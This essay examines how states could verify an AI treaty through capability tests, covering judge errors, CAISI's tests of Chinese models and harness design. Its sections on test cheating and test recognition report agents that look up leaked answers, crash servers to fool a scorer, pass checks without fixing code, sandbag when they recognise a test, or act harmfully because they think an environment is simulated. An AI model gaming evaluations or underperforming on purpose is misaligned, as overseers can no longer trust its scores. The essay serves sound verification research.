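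Two language models and human reviewers judged the same attempts. Britain's AI Security Institute reports in its summary, *International joint testing exercise*, that one model disagreed with the human verdict in about 23 percent of cases and the other in about 28 percent. The disagreement rate varied by language, from 15 to 36 percent for the first model and from 23 to 41 percent for the second.

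These rates reflect disagreement among the human annotators as well as errors by the judges. The annotators differed, for example, over whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. But some of the judges' mistakes were clear. In one task, a user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as harmless. In another, a judge recorded that the agent had started on a harmful task but still labelled the result an "outright refusal".

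The effect of such errors on a total score depends on their direction. Human annotators passed about 35 percent of the attempts. If a judge disagreed with them on 23 percent of attempts, its pass rate would still be 35 percent if half the errors went each way, but 58 percent if every error was a wrongly passed attempt. In most languages the judges were too lenient, so their scores made the agents look safer than the annotators' scores did.

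In the second half, the British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested the hacking ability of two open models on Cybench, a set of 40 difficult tasks, and InterCode, a set of 79 easier ones. All three ran the tests in Inspect, and for Cybench they used tasks and agents written by the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They started from identical settings, and each then varied something different.

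Most of the variations made little difference. Changing the prompt or removing one of the agent's tools had no significant effect in the main statistical analysis, and doubling the token limit from 2.5 to 5 million hardly helped. The choice of tasks mattered far more. The better model succeeded in 67.5 percent of its attempts at InterCode tasks and 10.5 percent of its attempts at Cybench tasks. Neither model was strong, and UK AISI warns that a tight token limit could hold back a more capable one.

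Faults in the test environment were common. Seah and colleagues searched the InterCode logs for phrases such as "Service unavailable" and found signs of a fault in 13 percent of one model's failed attempts and 40 percent of the other's. In one task, the instructions referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another, neither model could download a file it needed, and both failed all ten times, though a person could open the file in a browser.

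Agents could often solve the affected tasks another way, so the true scores would not have been 13 or 40 percent higher. But reading a few transcripts revealed an error that comparing national results would have missed, because a wrong file name in the instructions would mislead a model in every country that used them.

The full report on the exercise and the British summary differ on one result. In the full report, a higher temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is) worsened Model E's results and barely affected Model F's. The British summary reverses the two models. The full report gives detailed figures for Model E, so the summary probably swapped the labels. Better test software would not prevent such an error, because it happened after the testing.

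### The network's advice

The members finished their first joint guidance at their July 2026 meeting in Seoul. It covers automatically scored tests and mostly leaves out agents. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names agents as the next priority. The hacking test in the invented treaty is an agent test, so the parties would be working in the area where these institutes have agreed on the least.

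Under the guidance, scoring should always be the same for every model, but prompts and settings can differ because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. In the pilot, the difference in scoring rules on GSM8K was a fault to repair, while the different prompts on SQuAD2.0 revealed something about the model.

NAAIMES also advises testers to check an AI judge against human verdicts on a sample, and to consider using several judges. Before a full run, they should compare some early results with the developer's published scores, since a large gap may mean that the model isn't running properly. Under a treaty, however, a developer could publish a deliberately low score, and testers who adjusted their set-up until their results matched it would get the same misleading result.

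### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI has tested several Chinese models this year, and the models' developers have published their own scores. These comparisons resemble testing under a treaty more than the joint exercises do, because the two sides did not plan the tests together and their governments are rivals.

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April. According to CAISI (2026), the model matched American models about two months old in DeepSeek's own figures, but in CAISI's tests it matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Their results were much closer when both ran the same test. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, DeepSeek reported 90.1 percent and CAISI measured 90.4 percent.

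On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, the difference was larger. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, lists DeepSeek's figure as 80.6 percent, while CAISI's is 73.6 percent with a standard error of 2.8. CAISI notes that its scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its system prompt, agent software and token budget. This matters little when CAISI ranks models against each other, because it lowers all their scores, but it would matter a great deal against a fixed legal limit. If the limit were 77 percent, V4 would exceed it on DeepSeek's own test but not on CAISI's.

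The choice of tasks explains more of the six-month difference than the seven-point gap on one test does. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with the same agent software and token budgets, so differences between two countries' tools do not affect the comparison in the table below.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Three mathematics tests, average | 96% | 94% |
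| FrontierScience (science problems) | 74% | 72% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 74% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% |
| PortBench (programming) | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | 46% | 63% |

The two models are about equal in the first four rows. In the last three, which cover tests that DeepSeek's report did not feature, DeepSeek V4 is 14 to 17 points behind. DeepSeek may have trained the model on material resembling the well-known public tests, or the model may be weaker at long programming tasks and unfamiliar puzzles. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. CAISI committed to its list of tests in advance, so it didn't choose them because DeepSeek did badly on them.

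CAISI combines the tests with a method from school examinations called *item response theory*. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

A computer then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's scale, a model with 400 more points than another has ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 has 800 points and Opus 4.6 has 999, so Opus has about three times the odds. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, Opus should succeed about 76 percent of the time.

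The same method could help states that use different tasks, if some models are tested on both sets to link the two scales. But it assumes that a single number describes a model's ability, and the table does not fit that assumption well. A model with less ability should do worse on every test, yet DeepSeek V4 beat Opus in mathematics. The eight-month lag is therefore an average over CAISI's chosen subjects, and other subjects or weights would give a different figure. For example, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's technical report, compares models on Chinese writing, which CAISI's published table doesn't cover.

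The results for GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, follow a similar pattern. Z.ai placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in programming. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes it as probably the strongest open model for programming at its release. But GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent on PortBench, against 60.7 percent for Opus 4.8. On GPQA-Diamond, both scored about 91 percent.

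CAISI also avoided one source of disagreement by running the mathematics tests with a prompt that Z.ai had published, which asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without that prompt, GLM-5.2's scores were 5 to 10 percent lower. If an American team had written its own prompt and a Chinese team had used Z.ai's, they would have reported clearly different scores for the same model on the same questions.

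The third model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, came out in July. The British and American institutes tested it together, but only on hacking. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack. The leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). In a simulated company network where an attack takes 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5.

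Public rankings gave a different impression. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 outranked the standard version of Claude Opus 4.8 on Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, and tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The ranking and the institutes' results can both be right, because votes on everyday answers don't measure a model's ability to attack a browser.

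The joint test gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24 percent on ExploitBench, whereas CAISI's own assessment from the same month gives 21.4 percent, with a standard error of 0.9. Neither document explains the difference. CAISI helped produce both figures, so a gap of two or three points between rival countries' tools would be weak evidence of cheating.

UK AISI separately tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 on hacking, using its own short tasks and simulated networks. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that the institute found such open models to be four to seven months behind the best closed ones. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out about four months earlier. The two institutes used largely different tasks but reached compatible conclusions once they expressed them as a lag in months, although a range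 as wide as four to seven months makes agreement easier.

### Chinese tests and private tests

No Chinese institute appears to have published its own tests of these three models, so nobody can yet compare American and Chinese government-style results for them. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) covers hacking, manipulation, deception and self-replication, but it came out in February, before any of the three models.

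American and Chinese testers have both evaluated an older model, Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI found it the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025, but still behind the leading American ones. *DeepSight* (2026), a Chinese safety-testing toolkit, ranks it first of 14 models, ahead of GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. *DeepSight* averages results across nine kinds of risk, including manipulation and deliberate underperformance, and it places the old GPT-4o above GPT-5.2, so it isn't ranking ability. Because the two countries tested the model under separate specifications, neither result can confirm or refute the other.

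China has independent testers. Concordia AI's *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* introduces a platform that tracks models from 15 developers worldwide, including OpenAI and DeepSeek, for hacking, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. Concordia also works with developers. It wrote its guidance on open models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), jointly with staff of Z.ai. That is a normal way to write guidance, but another government might object if Concordia then scored a Z.ai model for a treaty.

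A Chinese institute that wanted to check CAISI's findings could repeat only some of them. GPQA-Diamond, SWE-bench Verified, ExploitBench and the mathematics tests are public. These are not:

- PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps to itself
- the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, which the ARC Prize Foundation shows to few outsiders
- CAISI's own version of CVE-Bench, a hacking test that feeds into its overall scores
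- its tests of whether models refuse dangerous requests and resist hijacking

Two of the three tests on which DeepSeek V4 fell well behind Opus 4.6 are on this list. The American conclusion therefore depends largely on tests that China would have to take on trust. Keeping the questions secret stops developers from training on them, but it also means the host party cannot tell a hard private test from a faulty one.

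Private tests do contain faults. In late 2025, CAISI used a language model to search its own logs for cheating and checked the results by hand. In its private version of CVE-Bench, an agent is supposed to break into a server through a particular software flaw. In one task, the flaw would put the server into an endless loop. GPT-4o instead kept sending the server random data until it stopped responding, and the scoring program counted that as a success. Several other models also bypassed the intended flaw, often on the same tasks. The developers of the public version had meanwhile found and closed similar loopholes, and CAISI planned to adopt their fixes.

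### What separate tools still share

Separate institutes often build on the same software. CAISI used the built-in agent from Inspect, the British platform, for its agent tests of DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2. It also rewrote ExploitBench for Inspect and used an existing Inspect version of FrontierScience. If Inspect's agent mishandled a model's commands, British and American scores could both be too low, and their agreement would wrongly seem to confirm them.

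NAAIMES recommends platforms such as Inspect or Moonshot because they reduce the errors of writing everything from scratch and make results easier for others to repeat. Both reasons are sound, but the comparison in the pilot worked because the teams had handled the model's answers differently. If all three had copied the same answer rule and token limit, they would have agreed on a score about six points too low.

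Public test sets are another common source of error. Cybench uses tasks from past hacking competitions, and people have posted solutions to many of them online. CAISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 had looked up such solutions during tests. CAISI had also accidentally left the answer to one task in a configuration file, and agents found it. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice fetched a newer version of the code in which someone had already fixed the problem. Successful cheating was rare in most of these tests. OpenAI's o4-mini, for instance, passed five of 498 programming tasks with changes that satisfied the checks without properly fixing the problem, which added about one percentage point to its score.

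Unlike the wrong file name in InterCode, these faults make a model look more capable than it is. Two national tools would expose some of them if the tools differed in a relevant setting. For example, a tool that blocked internet access would give GPT-5 a lower score on Cybench than one that allowed it, and the teams would see why from the logs.

Test tools built separately can all rely on the same serving software. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that Moonshot AI recommends three programs for running Kimi K3. National teams that followed this advice would all use software chosen by the company whose model they were checking. CAISI avoids part of the risk by downloading the weights of Chinese models and running them on its own servers instead of sending questions to the developer, but it still uses the developer's recommended settings.

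To check that a model was running properly, CAISI reproduced the developers' scores on GPQA-Diamond and, for GLM-5.2, also on a mathematics test. Matching scores rule out a badly damaged model, but they are weaker evidence that a model runs properly in agent tests, which can take hundreds of steps. A fault that appears only in very long conversations would not affect the answer to a short science question.

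AI judges may be the hardest part to make independent. In the third exercise, the two judges contradicted the human verdict in an average of 23 and 28 percent of cases. If their errors had been independent, both would have contradicted it in about 6.4 percent of cases (0.23 × 0.28), but the averages alone allow anything from zero to 23 percent. Comparing the two judges would not reveal these joint errors, because on a pass-or-fail score two judges that are both wrong give the same verdict.

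The judges seem to have found the same things difficult. Both disagreed with the annotators most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Both were usually too lenient, but stricter than the annotators in Mandarin. Differences between languages alone would add few joint errors. If both judges had their lowest disagreement rates in one half of the languages and their highest in the other half, they would err together in 9.1 percent of cases, compared with 8.2 percent if their errors were independent. Shared misreadings of particular tasks, such as the one about stolen accounts, could raise the figure much further.

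Direct measurements of how often language models make the same mistakes come from programming. Nogueira and colleagues found that even programs written by different models failed together too often to count as independent. Judging an agent's behaviour is a different task, but the result suggests that two states should not treat their judges as independent just because different companies made them.

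### Models that recognise a test

The errors described so far are all in the tools. But a tool that works perfectly can still give a misleading score if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result.

Suppose a model can solve 80 percent of the hacking tasks but recognises 40 percent of its attempts as tests and deliberately fails those. Its score will be 0.80 × 0.60, or 48 percent, just under the treaty's limit. If every country's simulated network gives the model the same clues that it is being tested, every tool will report about 48 percent. The error cancels out when the parties compare results, as a shared bias does in the laboratories' En statistic.

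A second tool helps only if the model recognises it less often. If another country's test looked so realistic that the model recognised only 10 percent of attempts, the score on that test would be 72 percent. The 24-point gap would be far too large to be due to chance, though the parties might at first attribute it to the difficulty of the tasks.

There is solid evidence that models recognise tests, but less evidence about how much this changes their scores. In the third joint exercise, Seah and colleagues noticed at least two English-language attempts by one model and five by the other in which the agent seemed aware of being in a simulation. In one of these, the agent invented a false identity and filled in an application for a US social security number, then cautioned that people should use "such simulations" responsibly. It apparently complied because it thought nothing was real. Such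 behaviour would make a model look more dangerous in a test than it is in use, whereas a state trying to hide an ability would want the model to look less dangerous.

Newer models can also make the reverse mistake. The newsletter Last Week in AI summarises a review of 141,006 test runs. The review found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 decided a real environment was simulated and published a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software. It also found that Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking after recognising that its surroundings were real. A model's belief about whether it is in a test therefore doesn't always determine what it does, and testers can't predict from that belief alone which way the model will err.

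Testers can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, and NAAIMES advises them to report any they find. It also warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and that measuring this remains an open problem. A realistic test gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested. In the third exercise, some clues came from badly imitated tools, such as a copy of the programming site GitHub that did not accept the site's usual search commands.

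Training could make the problem worse for a jointly certified tool, because a state with a copy could train its model to recognise the tool's network, file names and instructions. It could not do the same with another country's private test, though the model might still notice features common to most simulated networks, such as the absence of real users.

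## Ways to combine separate and shared tools in an AI treaty

It is harder for a state to train a model to pass a rival's private tests than shared ones, but the state also has more reason to keep the rival's tool away from its secrets. Published proposals for AI treaties address parts of this problem but contain little about who would write the testing software.

### What the proposals say

Scher and Thiergart call the testing code for their sealed processor "mutually verified". An inspector could also compare hashes of the model's weights to confirm that the tested model is the one in use. Later, rival states might jointly design an "Evaluations Bot", an AI system that would test each side's models without passing on their secrets. The testing code and the bot would each be a single shared tool. "Mutually verified" doesn't specify who writes the code. Code for thorough tests may also be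 hard to approve in advance, because evaluators may need to retrain the model or look inside it.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, favour combining shared infrastructure with separate test items. They want teams from rival states to build the infrastructure together, or else to develop it in public and pay outsiders who find flaws. They warn that even the United States and China could miss something if they worked alone or only with each other. But they think each state should write its own test items and never show them to another state. They also suggest that many actors could develop private tests, compare the results, and check the tools more closely if the results diverge. This suggestion is the closest published idea to comparing separate harnesses, but it takes up only a few sentences.

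In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also combine shared and separate parts. The devices that monitor a data centre would have the same simple design in every country, and all parties would examine it. They also propose a backup set of tests that runs on separate chips and could use different test data. They do not say which organisations should do the checking, and they assume that suitable tests already exist. Harack and colleagues likewise take no position on whether an international institution should be in charge.

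Suitable tests may be the hardest part to supply. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published Scher and Thiergart's report, writes in its *Summary* that in 2026 AI capabilities were still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them. The hardware firm Amodo has begun some of the engineering, and its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot system for rerunning a data centre's computations. The system would help show which model ran on the chips, but not whether a hacking test had scored that model correctly.

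Harack and colleagues also calculate what a second mechanism adds. If a cheat has a 20 percent chance of getting past one mechanism and a 5 percent chance of getting past another, the chance of getting past both is 1 percent. They say this assumes that the two mechanisms fail independently. If every trick that defeats the stronger mechanism also defeats the weaker one, the chance is 5 percent, and the weaker mechanism adds nothing.

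### Four arrangements

The comparison below is inferred from evidence in other fields, not taken from any of these proposals, and no treaty has tested it. The table compares one certified tool, fully separate tools that each have their own specification, and two mixtures. In the first mixture, **common cases**, each state writes its own code, but all states run the same tasks and report every attempt in the same format. In the second, **reference tool**, each state has its own harness, but all states also accept one small program that reads the recorded attempts and counts the successes.

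| Error | One certified tool | Fully separate tools | Common cases | Reference tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest bug | Affects every test until someone finds it | Affects one state's results, but looks like a difference in tasks | Shows up on particular tasks, unless the teams made the same mistake | A recount exposes scoring bugs, but not bugs that spoil the recording |
| Shared misreading | Stays hidden | May show, if the states understand the ability differently | Stays hidden if it lies in the common tasks | Stays hidden if the reference tool's rules contain it |
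| Planted fault | Affects every test | Affects one tool, but is easy to explain away | Affects one tool, and shows if it is larger than the tolerance | Affects one tool, and even a small scoring fault shows |
| False report | A rerun can expose it | Other states have only their own different tests to set against it | Other states' results contradict it task by task | Anyone with the original recording can recount it |

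The reference tool can reveal small scoring faults because both tools score the same recordings, so chance can't explain a difference between their counts. If a national tool wrongly rejected 2 percent of 2,500 recorded attempts, the two counts would differ by 50, and engineers could look at each of those attempts.

Experts might also plausibly believe that a second tool like the small program is perfect, though only at counting what the harness recorded.

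### Planted faults

With one certified tool, a single planted fault could give every party the same wrong results. A fault that lowered all scores would help rivals as much as the state that planted it, so a careful state would prefer one that affects only its own model. For example, the scoring code might reject any answer that contains a certain rare phrase, and the state could train its model to use that phrase in most of its answers. Tests of other countries' models and trial runs on a well-known model would still be accurate.

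With separate tools, this fault would affect only the tool that contained it. The state that planted it would get a falsely low score for its model from its own tool, but other states' tools would score the model correctly. To hide the violation, that state would have to get the same fault into every tool that tested its model.

A planted fault could affect several tools at once through a component they share, such as the agent software or the program that runs the model. The fault might not be visible in the tools' source code. Baker and colleagues point out that firmware, the basic software built into a device, could hide its own malicious properties, as some compilers have done. They suggest running the same computations on devices from different suppliers, which can expose a hidden function as long as the suppliers haven't coordinated. Their suggestion concerns chips, but the same reasoning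 applies to test software. States that want protection from planted faults should therefore list the components their tools share and examine those most closely.

More people look for faults in a shared tool. Suppose one of five states plants a fault, and each of the other four has a 50 percent chance of finding it. If their chances are independent, all four will miss it about 6 percent of the time (0.5⁴). But some faults are harder to find than others. If half of all planted faults are easy, with a 90 percent chance of discovery by each state, and half are hard, with a 10 percent chance, each state still finds 50 percent on average, but all four miss the fault 33 percent of the time. A skilled state would plant a hard fault, which the other four would all miss about 66 percent of the time.

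Public prizes for finding flaws could bring in people who look in different places. The prizes would have to be large. Baker and colleagues note that technology companies rarely pay more than $100,000 even for a critical hardware flaw, and a government that wanted to hide a banned model might pay far more for the same discovery. That government could also find an accidental bug in the shared tool, tell nobody and train its model to exploit it, which would leave no planted fault for anyone to trace.

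The parties could measure how well their reviewers catch faults by hiring a hostile team to plant some in a copy of the tool. One existing project takes a similar approach. According to Amodo, the startup Lucid Computing runs a test site for verification equipment where a government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures.

Unlike a single tool, separate tools would also let a state design its own harness to exaggerate rivals' scores or spy on their models. Other tools' results would contradict an exaggerated score, but they wouldn't reveal spying.

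### How many approvals each choice needs

Every foreign tool used on a host's model needs that host's approval. With *n* parties, one shared tool needs *n* approvals. If each party has its own tool, each host has to approve *n* − 1 foreign ones, for *n*(*n* − 1) approvals in all.

| Parties | One shared tool | Separate tools | Separate tools plus a shared reference tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
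| 5 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| 10 | 10 | 90 | 100 |

These counts make separate tools look somewhat worse than they are. A host mainly has to certify that a foreign tool won't leak, which is less work than joint certification. Many countries will also have no model worth testing. If only two of five parties have one, separate tools need eight approvals (two hosts with four foreign tools each), while the shared tool still needs five because every party relies on its results. A refusal also does less damage with separate tools, because it blocks one country's tool at one host instead of stopping all testing.

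Updates widen the difference further. If engineers revise every harness four times a year, five parties face 20 approvals a year with a shared tool and 80 with separate ones. Separate tools also raise the risk of a leak. If each approved foreign tool has a 1 percent chance of containing a leak that the host missed, a host that approves four tools has about a 4 percent chance of missing at least one.

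A host can reduce the damage by limiting what a tool may send out. A tool that reports only "legal" or "illegal" releases one *bit*, the information in one yes-or-no answer. A total score for 2,500 attempts needs about 11 bits, and a list of which attempts succeeded can carry up to 2,500. Full logs contain much more. But engineers need the longer reports when two tools disagree.

Even a very short test result can reveal sensitive information. Harack and colleagues imagine a foreign state using a secret test to check whether a military model recognises a particular camouflage pattern. If it doesn't, that state has learned how to hide its vehicles. They would let the host read the testing code and refuse to run it, and they propose running sensitive tests in a neutral country, in a data centre that both sides inspect and control. No one has built such a data centre, and they acknowledge that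 its security would be hard to guarantee.

### A procedure for comparing results

The proposals don't include a full routine for comparing two harnesses. The one below is a suggestion based on practices in laboratories, arms control and joint AI testing. It assumes that the states run the same 100 tasks.

1. Every tool tests the same known model, one whose weights all the parties have.
2. The parties agree how far apart two scores may be, before anyone tests the new model.
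3. Each state tests the new model and seals its results.
4. All the states open their results together and compare them task by task.
5. If the scores are too far apart, the teams share their logs for the tasks that caused the gap.
6. Each team reruns those tasks with the other team's settings.
7. A body named in the treaty decides whatever remains, within a fixed time.

Testing the known model shows only whether the tools agree. If one tool always reads two points higher than another, the teams should find out why. Subtracting two points from that tool's later results would be risky, because the difference may not be the same for other models, just as a formula from Nevada didn't suit Kazakhstan.

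With 25 trials per task, the gap between two correct scores has a standard deviation of up to 1.4 points. A tolerance of 4 points would raise a false alarm in about one comparison in 200. If five tools test the model, there are ten pairs to compare, and the highest and lowest scores would differ by more than 4 points about 4 percent of the time.

To seal a result, a state publishes a hash of it, which stops the state from adjusting its score after seeing a rival's. The state has to add a long random number to the file before hashing it. Otherwise, because 2,500 attempts allow only 2,501 possible scores, a rival could hash each one and see which matched.

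Suppose Country A and Country B both test A's new model. On an older model, A's tool gave 31 percent and B's gave 32, so the tools seemed to agree. On the new model, A reports 44 percent and B reports 54. The legal limit is 50 percent, and the 10-point gap is far outside the tolerance.

The tools' results agree on 85 tasks, apart from small differences that chance can explain. On the other 15, the model succeeded in 20 percent of attempts with A's tool and 80 percent with B's. Those tasks account for 9 points of the 10-point difference (15 × 0.6).

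The teams share the logs for these 15 tasks. The tasks are all long, and A's tool ended most attempts early. Both tools have a limit of 2 million tokens, as the specification requires. But A's tool counts all the text the model rereads at each step, while B's counts only new text, and the specification doesn't define which text to count. The difference didn't show up with the older model because that model ended its attempts at long tasks well before reaching either tool's limit.

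Each team reruns the 15 tasks with the other's counting method. A's total rises to 53 percent and B's falls to 45. Swapping this one setting moves both scores by nine points in opposite directions, which is good evidence that the counting method caused the gap.

Logs can't be used to settle the remaining question of what "token limit" means in the treaty. B can argue that the treaty restricts what a model can do, and that a test that cuts the model off early doesn't measure this. A can reply that the parties chose 50 percent with the stricter count in mind. The named body has to choose, and it should write its answer into the specification to prevent the same dispute later.

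A's choice helped A and may have been deliberate. The logs aren't enough to determine whether it was, either, but a record of past disputes might help. If honest mistakes are as likely to hurt the host as to help it, five in a row would all help the host only about 3 percent of the time.

### Who decides, and what happens meanwhile

Harack and colleagues suggest that assessors from neutral states might see more of each side's secrets than a rival could. In the strictest version, an assessor works inside the neutral data centre and sends out a single bit for each judgement. That would work for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a log is genuine, but a ruling on token limits needs reasons, because the parties have to apply it to later tests.

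Baker and colleagues expect hosts to trust a third party more readily than a rival, but they warn that it could take longer to set up and be less effective. They mention one compromise, a national office that employs citizens of other countries. They also list steps a verifying state could take when signs of a violation are ambiguous, from asking for clarification to demanding a temporary halt at a data centre.

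The treaty would also have to specify whether a country may release its model while a dispute continues. Allowing release gives a country that expects to lose a reason to drag out every step, while forbidding it lets a rival delay a legal model by inventing disagreements. A short deadline limits both kinds of delay, but it also gives engineers less time to find the cause of a disagreement.

### Secret test items

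Harack and colleagues recommend secret test items, which stop a host from training its model to fail them. But the host then can't tell a hard test from a faulty one, as with the American tests of Chinese models.

States could use both shared and separate test tools. Suppose that all the parties share 100 tasks and Country B also has 40 secret ones. Several older models score about 40 percent on the shared tasks and 42 percent on the secret ones, so the secret tasks seem to be about 2 points easier. A new model scores 38 percent on the shared tasks and 61 percent on the secret ones. The difference in difficulty would explain only about 2 points of that 23-point gap, leaving about 21 unexplained.

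The host may have trained the model to fail the shared tasks, or the secret tasks may happen to need skills in which the new model is unusually strong, which is quite possible with only 40 of them. The result would justify an investigation, but it would be weak evidence of a violation. The secret tasks don't have to be comparable with anyone else's when used this way, because the legal limit still applies to the shared ones.

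A secret task may not stay secret once it runs on the host's computers, because the host may be able to record it. Unless the hardware is very secure, the state that wrote the task should assume it can use it only once. Secret tasks also fail against some kinds of cheating. Harack and colleagues describe a model that performs badly unless its user enters a password known only to the host. Without the password, the model would do equally badly on shared and secret tasks.

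The host also needs protection against unfair secret tests. Harack and colleagues propose that a state declare exactly what its secret test is for. The parties could then randomly replace parts of the test with openly developed ones, and a sharp change in its behaviour would suggest that the declaration was false. A simpler safeguard would be for the test's writer to share a hash of the tasks before the test and publish the tasks a year or two later. The host could then check whether they were fair, and the writer would need new tasks by then anyway.

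### States that can't test models themselves

Many governments lack both the engineers to write a test harness and the chips to run a large model, so if countries used separate tools, these governments would have to rely on somebody else's. A single certified tool would at least let them see the same results as everyone else and send experts to help examine the tool.

Baker and colleagues argue that, in intelligence gathering, a third country could trust the United States to check on China, and China to check on the United States, because each has an interest in catching the other. The same might hold for test tools. If American and Chinese tools both show that a Chinese model is under the limit, a third country has some reason to believe the result. It has less reason if both powers want a loose limit, or if their tools use the same software.

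A small state could also join with others to pay for a common laboratory, or take on a task that needs less equipment. The reference tool only reads recordings and counts successes, so a country without large data centres could run it. Such a country could also keep the sealed results until the agreed time. These tasks would give small states a real part in the checks, though not the ability to find out independently what a model can do.

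### The case for one tool and the case for several

Supporters of a single tool can argue that it makes better use of scarce experts. If each of five states can spare 20 engineers, a shared tool gets 100. With separate tools, each team of 20 has to build and maintain its own tool and also examine the other four. A single tool also gives one score, which leaves a country with an illegal model less room to dispute the result. Where the specification is vague, the parties have to agree on its meaning only once, before they are in a dispute over a particular model.

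But many of the 100 engineers will overlook the same faults, and there will be no second tool to reveal them. Rival states have also never used a jointly built instrument of this complexity in a real inspection.

One reason to use several tools is that a government making a security decision may not accept a result that its own engineers can't reproduce. Separate tools also reveal mistakes that nobody was looking for. In the 2024 pilot, for example, they showed that Singapore's score was about six points too low. A fault planted in one tool would also be much less useful, since other countries' tools would give different results.

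Critics of separate tools can point to the dispute over Soviet nuclear tests, where separate measurements gave each government a reason to believe what it already suspected. Rivals might also refuse to share their logs, and then a disagreement between the tools would show that something was wrong, but not where. A country over the limit could blame the foreign tool every time. Common tasks and a known model would make that excuse harder to sustain, but only if the states agreed on them before they had results to defend.
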